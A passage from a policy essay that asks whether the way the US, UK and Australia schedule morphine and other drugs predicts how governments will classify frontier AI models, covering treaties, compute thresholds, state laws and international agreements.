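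This is useful groundwork because governments can't rely on each other's results if a small change in the questions or software changes the score. But the network has no power over developers, and its members don't have to change how they regulate a model after a joint test.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have some freedom in how they apply this to private companies. The treaty has no special category for frontier models, so Britain could ratify it without creating one.

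The group of states that negotiated the Council of Europe treaty was also narrow for a worldwide agreement. Schwab and colleagues count eleven states from outside the Council that took part. Five were Latin American and the others were high-income countries. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia, so China was not involved.

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima Process, which includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the "most advanced AI systems". The code describes these systems in words and gives no compute figure. Companies can use a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to report how they follow the code.

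In August 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, neither of which has the power to put a model in a legal category. The panel's 40 scientists will summarise the evidence on AI every year without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting of governments for Geneva in July 2026.

| | Category of models | Shared cut-off | Duties |
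|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Frontier models, described in words | None; each company sets its own risk limits | Voluntary, for companies |
| Network of AI institutes | None | None | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | No frontier category | None | Binding on governments that ratify it |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The most advanced systems, described in words | None | Voluntary, for companies |
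| UN panel and meetings | None | None | None |

None of these bodies can bind countries by vote, as the Commission on Narcotic Drugs binds every country in the treaty when it votes to list a new opioid. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House paper that attributes the lack of serious coordination to rivalry between governments, weak institutions and private companies holding most of the data on what models can do. According to the paper, such coordination will become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Hodes is more optimistic and expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises gradually turn into shared tests and standards that customers insist on.

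### Agreement on duties, disagreement on models

The think tank CSIS compared nine documents to see how far rules for frontier AI had converged by June 2026. Six were American state laws or bills: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and texts from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the European Code, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for laws to regulate companies like itself. CSIS recorded each document's duties, who had to meet them, and which models and dangers the document covered.

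All nine require or recommend that developers write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess risks and reduce them. Nearly all also include security measures. As CSIS notes, they agree much less about which models to govern than about how to govern them. This is because they use different cut-offs and measure different things.

That fits the statutes, but they agree less closely on duties than it suggests. Two laws count as agreeing on risk assessment even if only one requires a company to consider large-scale manipulation of the public. The American texts define a catastrophe as at least 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or about $1 billion in damage, while a European "serious incident" can be a single death. CSIS presents this as a difference in how broadly each side defines harm, but the American definition determines which risks a company must plan for, while the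 European one determines which events it must report.

The choice of documents also favours a finding of agreement. Six of the nine come from one country, and their drafters borrowed from each other. The sample leaves out South Korea and China, and China's registration system would have been much harder to reconcile with the other documents. CSIS also wrongly says that SB 53 covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue and that it starts in 2027.

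CSIS itself does not think the nine texts developed independently. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that wrote part of the European Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few companies commented on nearly every text. The similarities therefore show how quickly ideas can spread among a small group of people, but they are weaker evidence that governments would reach the same rules on their own.

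### Whether the rules should be the same

Supporters of varied rules say states and countries can try different ones and learn which work. If the auditors that Illinois will require find serious problems that developers had missed, other states will have a reason to require auditors too. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies objected strongly, and later state bills left out the requirement.

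So far, however, legislators have mostly learned which laws can pass. They learn little about safety when they copy another state's law before its effects are known. New York's sponsors introduced the amendments in the first week of January 2026, only days after California's SB 53 took effect, so nobody could have known whether it prevented any accidents.

Governments may also want different rules. A single worldwide list of dangers would require the EU to drop harmful manipulation from its list or the American states to add it to theirs. Differences between laws also limit the damage from a bad definition. All three American laws use the same cut-off, so they all fail to cover models below it that are skilled at hacking, and New York no longer has the distillation rule that might have covered some of them.

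Those who want uniform rules mainly stress the cost of complying with many different ones. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". Maldonado calls unnecessary duties a "compliance tax". Neither they nor Freshfields give a figure for the cost.

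The cost argument is hard to assess without figures, but the patchwork of state laws is smaller than Peters suggests. Only three states have frontier laws, their cut-offs match, and the companies with the heaviest duties can presumably afford the lawyers. Cooley thinks a company could use a single compliance programme for California and New York if it allows for the differences.

Differences between AI laws probably cause the most trouble during an emergency. A developer that discovers a dangerous incident may face different deadlines in New York, California and the EU. Even if it chose to meet the shortest deadline everywhere, it would first have to work out whether the event counts as an incident under each law, while its engineers are trying to stop the harm.

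Governments could remove much of that cost by agreeing on one definition of an incident and one reporting form, even if they didn't agree on audits or fines. The clauses in California and New York that accept federal reporting standards do this in a limited way. If Congress created a suitable standard and both states accepted it, a developer could prepare one report for all three governments, and each state could still impose its own penalties.

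## Whether the morphine case predicts how AI models will be classified

No published work appears to argue in full from morphine to AI models, but the drug evidence suggests an argument with five steps:

1. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia impose similar duties on ordinary-strength morphine, a clear case of a useful but dangerous drug.
2. They treat weak morphine solution differently because it is near a cut-off.
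3. They differ most about drugs for which no treaty sets a minimum, such as kratom.
4. The causes of this pattern also affect how governments classify AI models.
5. Governments will therefore impose similar duties on the most capable models, differ about models near their cut-offs, and differ most while no treaty sets a minimum.

The claim about ordinary morphine is the best supported, since of the duties compared, only those on refills differed in kind among the three countries. The claim about cut-offs is based mainly on one product, although the countries' limits for codeine tablets follow the same pattern.

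The claim about treaties is weaker. The three countries disagree widely about heroin despite its treaty listing, so treaties seem only to rule out the most lenient option.

The morphine case is an uncertain guide to AI mostly because it is unclear why the three countries control morphine alike. If the reason is the Single Convention, governments should differ even about the strongest AI models, because no treaty covers them. If the reason is that officials had the same medical evidence, governments should agree about those models once they have similar evidence of danger. The morphine case can't settle which explanation is right, because both the treaty and the evidence were present.

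Ketamine slightly supports the second explanation, since all three countries restrict it even though no treaty requires them to. No treaty covers kratom either, but governments disagree about its dangers, and AI is probably closer to that case for now.

### Three predictions and the record so far

The argument's conclusion is too vague to test, but three narrower predictions follow from it:

1. Every government that creates a special tier for frontier models will require their developers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A tier without those duties would count against this.
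2. Governments with such tiers will disagree mainly about models within a factor of ten of a cut-off. Serious disputes about the most capable models would count against this.
3. Some large economies will have no special tier until a binding agreement requires one. The prediction fails if nearly all of them create one without an agreement.

The prediction about duties is fairly accurate. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all require both risk assessment and incident reports. South Korea is a looser match, because its companies must assess risks, prepare for accidents and send the ministry the results. The White House order is a clear exception, because it creates a category, the "covered frontier model", but no binding duties. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so the five laws amount to about three separate tests of the prediction.

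The strongest models are in the top tier everywhere that has one because they exceed every compute cut-off, so their placement does not count as a further success for the prediction. Only the duties attached to that tier could have turned out differently.

The prediction about cut-offs has a mixed record. In mid-2025, most of the large models on Epoch AI's list were between the EU's cut-off and California's. But the most serious dispute of 2026 was about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable products in the world, and did not involve a compute threshold. Open models are another problem for the prediction. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American companies' open models are exempt from the White House reviews. The EU's heaviest duties apply to open models too, so the two governments can disagree about an open model however far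 it exceeds the cut-off.

The prediction about missing tiers has held so far. Britain and Australia have no tiers, and only two of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied use a capability threshold.

Anyone writing these predictions in December 2026 already knows the record, so a good fit is weak evidence. Laws that governments pass by the end of 2028 would be a fairer test. Someone who knew nothing about morphine, only that no AI treaty exists, could have predicted that some countries would have no frontier tier. The prediction about cut-offs relies most on the drug comparison, and it has been the least accurate.

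### Whether a model is too changeable to compare with a drug

AI models are harder to define and measure than morphine, which looks like a strong reason to reject the comparison. Morphine is a single molecule, and a chemist can measure how much of it a bottle contains. A developer can retrain a model after release, users can modify an open model, and training compute only approximates what any version can do.

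But drug law also has to classify substances whose chemistry varies. *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) describes the five-part test that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has used to decide whether a drug has an accepted medical use. A drug has to pass every part, and the first is that its chemistry "must be known and reproducible". Marijuana fails that part because its chemistry varies widely between strains.

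In 2023 the US health department abandoned the DEA's test and recommended moving marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III. The Attorney General proposed the change the following year, without the DEA's support. The plant's chemistry was as variable as before, and it was just as popular. The DEA had treated that popularity as evidence of a high potential for abuse. Kreit attributes the change to a new reading of the same criteria.

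In April 2026 the acting US Attorney General moved marijuana in an approved medicine, or under a state medical licence, to Schedule III and left the rest in Schedule I. Two identical plants can now be in different schedules if only one of the growers has a licence. Anthropic similarly offers one model as both Fable and Mythos.

The marijuana case therefore shows that governments can classify something variable but are more likely to disagree about it. If two agencies of one government can read the same statute and choose different schedules, governments with different statutes have even more room to disagree about an AI model.

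Governments also lack a test for AI models as reliable as a chemical assay. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations, but developers do not have to disclose these decisions explicitly. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the decisions visible without dictating them. This would help two governments see why they had reached different conclusions about the same model, though it would not make them agree.

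The model may also be the wrong thing to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) note that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. A law that covers only the model would be like a drug schedule that lists morphine but not the preparations that contain it.

### The evidence governments had about morphine

Doctors had used morphine for well over a century before governments negotiated the Single Convention. They knew how it relieved pain and how it killed people. Nobody has comparable experience with a frontier model, which may be only a few months old when a government has to classify it.

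The nitazenes partly answer this objection. Morphine's long record helped officials judge these new opioids quickly, with little evidence of how people used them.

No AI model has dangers that everyone accepts as a point of comparison, as morphine does among opioids. Governments could agree on a reference model and ask whether each new model gives an attacker much more help than that one does. Anthropic argued in roughly this way when it showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. But a nitazene is easier to compare with morphine because both act on the same receptor, while two AI models can be equally good at finding software flaws and differ greatly in how much they help someone design a virus.

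Medicines regulators also have a better idea than AI regulators of which harms to look for. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the example of liver damage, a common danger of new medicines for which researchers have developed many measurements and statistics. The list of things that could go wrong with a medicine is infinite in theory but usually manageable in practice. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators of frontier AI may not know the possible harms well enough to assign probabilities to them.

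### Borders and the number of companies

Morphine shipments pass through customs, where officers can check the import and export certificates the treaty requires. This system would not work for AI models, because a person can send a model's parameters abroad as a file that no customs officer would see.

This objection is mainly about whether AI rules will work, not whether governments will choose similar ones. Strict schedules have not stopped drug smuggling either, including that of fentanyl, which was in a strict tier throughout. *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026) notes that fentanyl is easier to smuggle than heroin because it is many times stronger, and that nearly 80,000 people in the United States died of opioid overdoses in 2023.

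Governments can also control the hardware. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced chips are a better target than models because they are physical, expensive and scarce. Each of the sensitive goods on the main list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The argument depends on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of chips in one place. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or methods of training across many sites, would weaken it.

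Countries could classify frontier models more uniformly than drugs because regulators have only a few developers to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that drug approval works partly because a few firms dominate the industry.

But the small number of companies also gives their home governments unusual power, as foreign users of Fable discovered in June, and makes general categories less neutral. An official who reschedules a whole class of drugs affects many manufacturers, but with about seven frontier developers, a change in the cut-off from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 might benefit one easily identified company.

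### Whether treaty decisions are too slow for AI

The nitazene decisions of 2026 took about seven months from expert review to legal effect, and the decision on MDMB-FUBINACA took about thirteen. If the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows by a factor of

5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

in seven months and about 5.7 in thirteen. Suppose an international body had begun to review Fable 5 on the day of its release, 9 June 2026, and worked as fast as it did on the nitazenes. Its decision would have taken effect in January 2027, two months after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

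A treaty that listed models by name would therefore always be out of date. Governments can avoid this by listing a category, as China did when it banned nitazenes as a family. A compute threshold works the same way, because it covers each new model above it from the start. Governments would then be slow only in deciding when to change the threshold. That is easier to manage, but a threshold they review once every few years could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more for much of that time.

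### Whether another drug is a better precedent

One drug is a very small sample, and morphine may be unusual. The other drugs in the treaty comparison help a little, but they aren't a random sample. All three countries also have legal systems with English roots, so they may agree more often than the EU, South Korea and China would.

Ketamine is arguably a closer precedent for AI than morphine. It has obvious benefits and real dangers, no treaty controls it, and governments restrict it in similar but not identical ways. If governments had treated AI like ketamine, most would by now have created some special controls for frontier models, with moderate differences between countries, but Britain and Australia have not done so.

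Kratom fits the present situation better, because national rules for kratom, like those for frontier models, range from strict controls to no special rules at all. But a matching drug is easy to find once the result is known. Ketamine, kratom and morphine lead to three different forecasts, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have used drug law to choose among them.

### What an analogy can establish

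Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology much more thoroughly than with drugs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops quickly in uncertain directions.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are quite different. It can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. People also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

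The review probably makes the analogy look somewhat more useful than it is, because it excluded works that made no recommendations for AI. A work that simply rejected the nuclear comparison might therefore not be among the 43. Still, the reply is reasonable and applies to morphine. Drug law offers a clear way to separate labels, cut-offs and duties. It also shows that governments can give an international body the power to bind them by vote.

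Hatz defends three uses, none of which is forecasting. Forecasting from drug law works only if the same causes operate in both fields, so the differences between the fields matter a great deal. Borrowing a concept requires only that the concept be clear. The morphine case is therefore more useful for designing AI rules than for predicting them.

Carpenter and Ezell offer a better method for testing an analogy, which is to list the assumptions behind medicines regulation and check whether each holds for frontier AI. Medicines regulation assumes that regulators can identify the product and the company, measure the risks, and see when a company develops or tests something. With frontier AI, the product is hard to identify and the risks are hard to measure. Many people may also develop, modify and use the same model, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

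Drug scheduling requires less than drug approval, because a company doesn't have to run trials for a regulator. But it still requires an identifiable product and some agreement about the danger, the two requirements that AI fits worst.

People also use the analogy with drug regulation to support opposite conclusions. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus proposed a body like the Food and Drug Administration to weigh the risks and benefits of AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such a body could punish companies the government disliked, just as the Food and Drug Administration could order extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. Both sides describe things a medicines regulator can do, so the analogy alone is not enough to choose between them.

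### What a minimum for AI would need

If treaties narrow differences between countries by ruling out the most lenient option, a treaty on AI could change the forecast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies the conditions for a stricter treaty that would cap the compute used to train any model. The members would be China and the NATO countries, and the cap would rise when the world was better prepared.

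Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much national sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. For example, governments could easily check whether a fixed period had passed, but not whether AI had become safe in that time. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with it.

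The drug treaty largely avoids this conflict. Its limit of 0.2% morphine is easy to verify and directly related to the strength of a dose, even if it ignores the size of the bottle. An AI treaty would have to choose between compute, which is a poor measure of danger, and capability tests, which developers can learn to defeat.

Checking compliance would be harder too. Under the Single Convention, two governments record each shipment and can compare their figures. The EU's most demanding AI duties, by contrast, depend on what developers declare about themselves. A recent open letter, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute. An international body would need the same capacity, as well as access to models in several countries. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the secret White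 House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Countries would also need a reason to join a treaty. Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify national rules for frontier AI, and an agreement not to export advanced chips to countries without a certificate. The International Narcotics Control Board has a similar power to recommend that countries stop trading drugs with a particular country, but Belfield's proposal would be much stronger because exporters would have agreed in advance to act.

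Nuclear history suggests a problem with this plan. The 1946 Baruch Plan would have put nuclear technology under international control. Some of the research that Hatz reviewed attributes its failure to Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance. China might have the same suspicion about a treaty that depends on access to American-controlled chips. According to the same research, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because both superpowers had become vulnerable and had an interest in limiting other countries.

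Governments would also want to be able to end or leave an AI treaty. Most of the eight treaties that Finke examined, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, let a member withdraw, but none sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. For AI, the paper recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

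The notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a frontier data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months. If an outside country started building one, members would need to be free to respond by the time it was ready. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction became faster.

A treaty that set only minimum duties, as the Single Convention does for morphine, would be easier to accept than a cap. Requiring a company to assess risks, protect its model and report serious incidents would not stop it from training a better model than its competitors. Members would have less reason to leave, so the treaty could probably have a longer notice period for withdrawal. They might still refuse to let a majority vote bind them, as a vote of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can. Finke would require members to agree on the new organisation's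 proposals, because some governments worry about AI much more than others.

Political interest has grown during 2026. The president of the European Commission called in September for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). After the American elections in November, the EU renewed efforts to negotiate a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk also reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The companies' answers could help governments build the shared evidence they had for morphine but lack for AI.

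### Whether AI tiers bundle too much together

Governments that agreed about a danger could still choose different tiers, because each tier combines several decisions. Lawrence and Pozen call the American drug schedules a "preset regulatory menu". Putting a drug in Schedule II, for example, limits national production and makes it harder for manufacturers to register.

They would nevertheless keep the schedules and add two new ones, which would allow some non-medical use under strict controls. They argue that if Congress wrote a separate law for each drug, that drug's manufacturers would have more influence over the result. General categories also encourage the public and Congress to debate the principles.

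*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) describes three ways to classify AI systems. A switch is a yes-or-no test, a ladder is a series of risk levels, and a matrix classifies systems along several dimensions. Drug schedules are mostly ladders. The EU's systemic-risk category works like a switch, since all the duties apply at once to any model that qualifies. California uses a small matrix based on compute and revenue.

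The EU's category has some of the same fault as the drug schedules. Suppose the Commission designated a fairly small model only because it was very good at hacking. A developer following the Code of Practice would also have to consider biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. This should do less harm than in drug law because the duties are more flexible. A developer can deal briefly with a danger that its model plainly doesn't pose, while a pharmacist has to apply a ban on refills in full.

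Separate tiers for each danger would fit models better but make international agreement harder. If a law set one cut-off for testing and another for security for each of the four dangers in the Code, two governments would have to agree on eight cut-offs instead of one. A treaty could leave the choice of cut-offs to its members, as the Single Convention lets each country arrange its own schedules.
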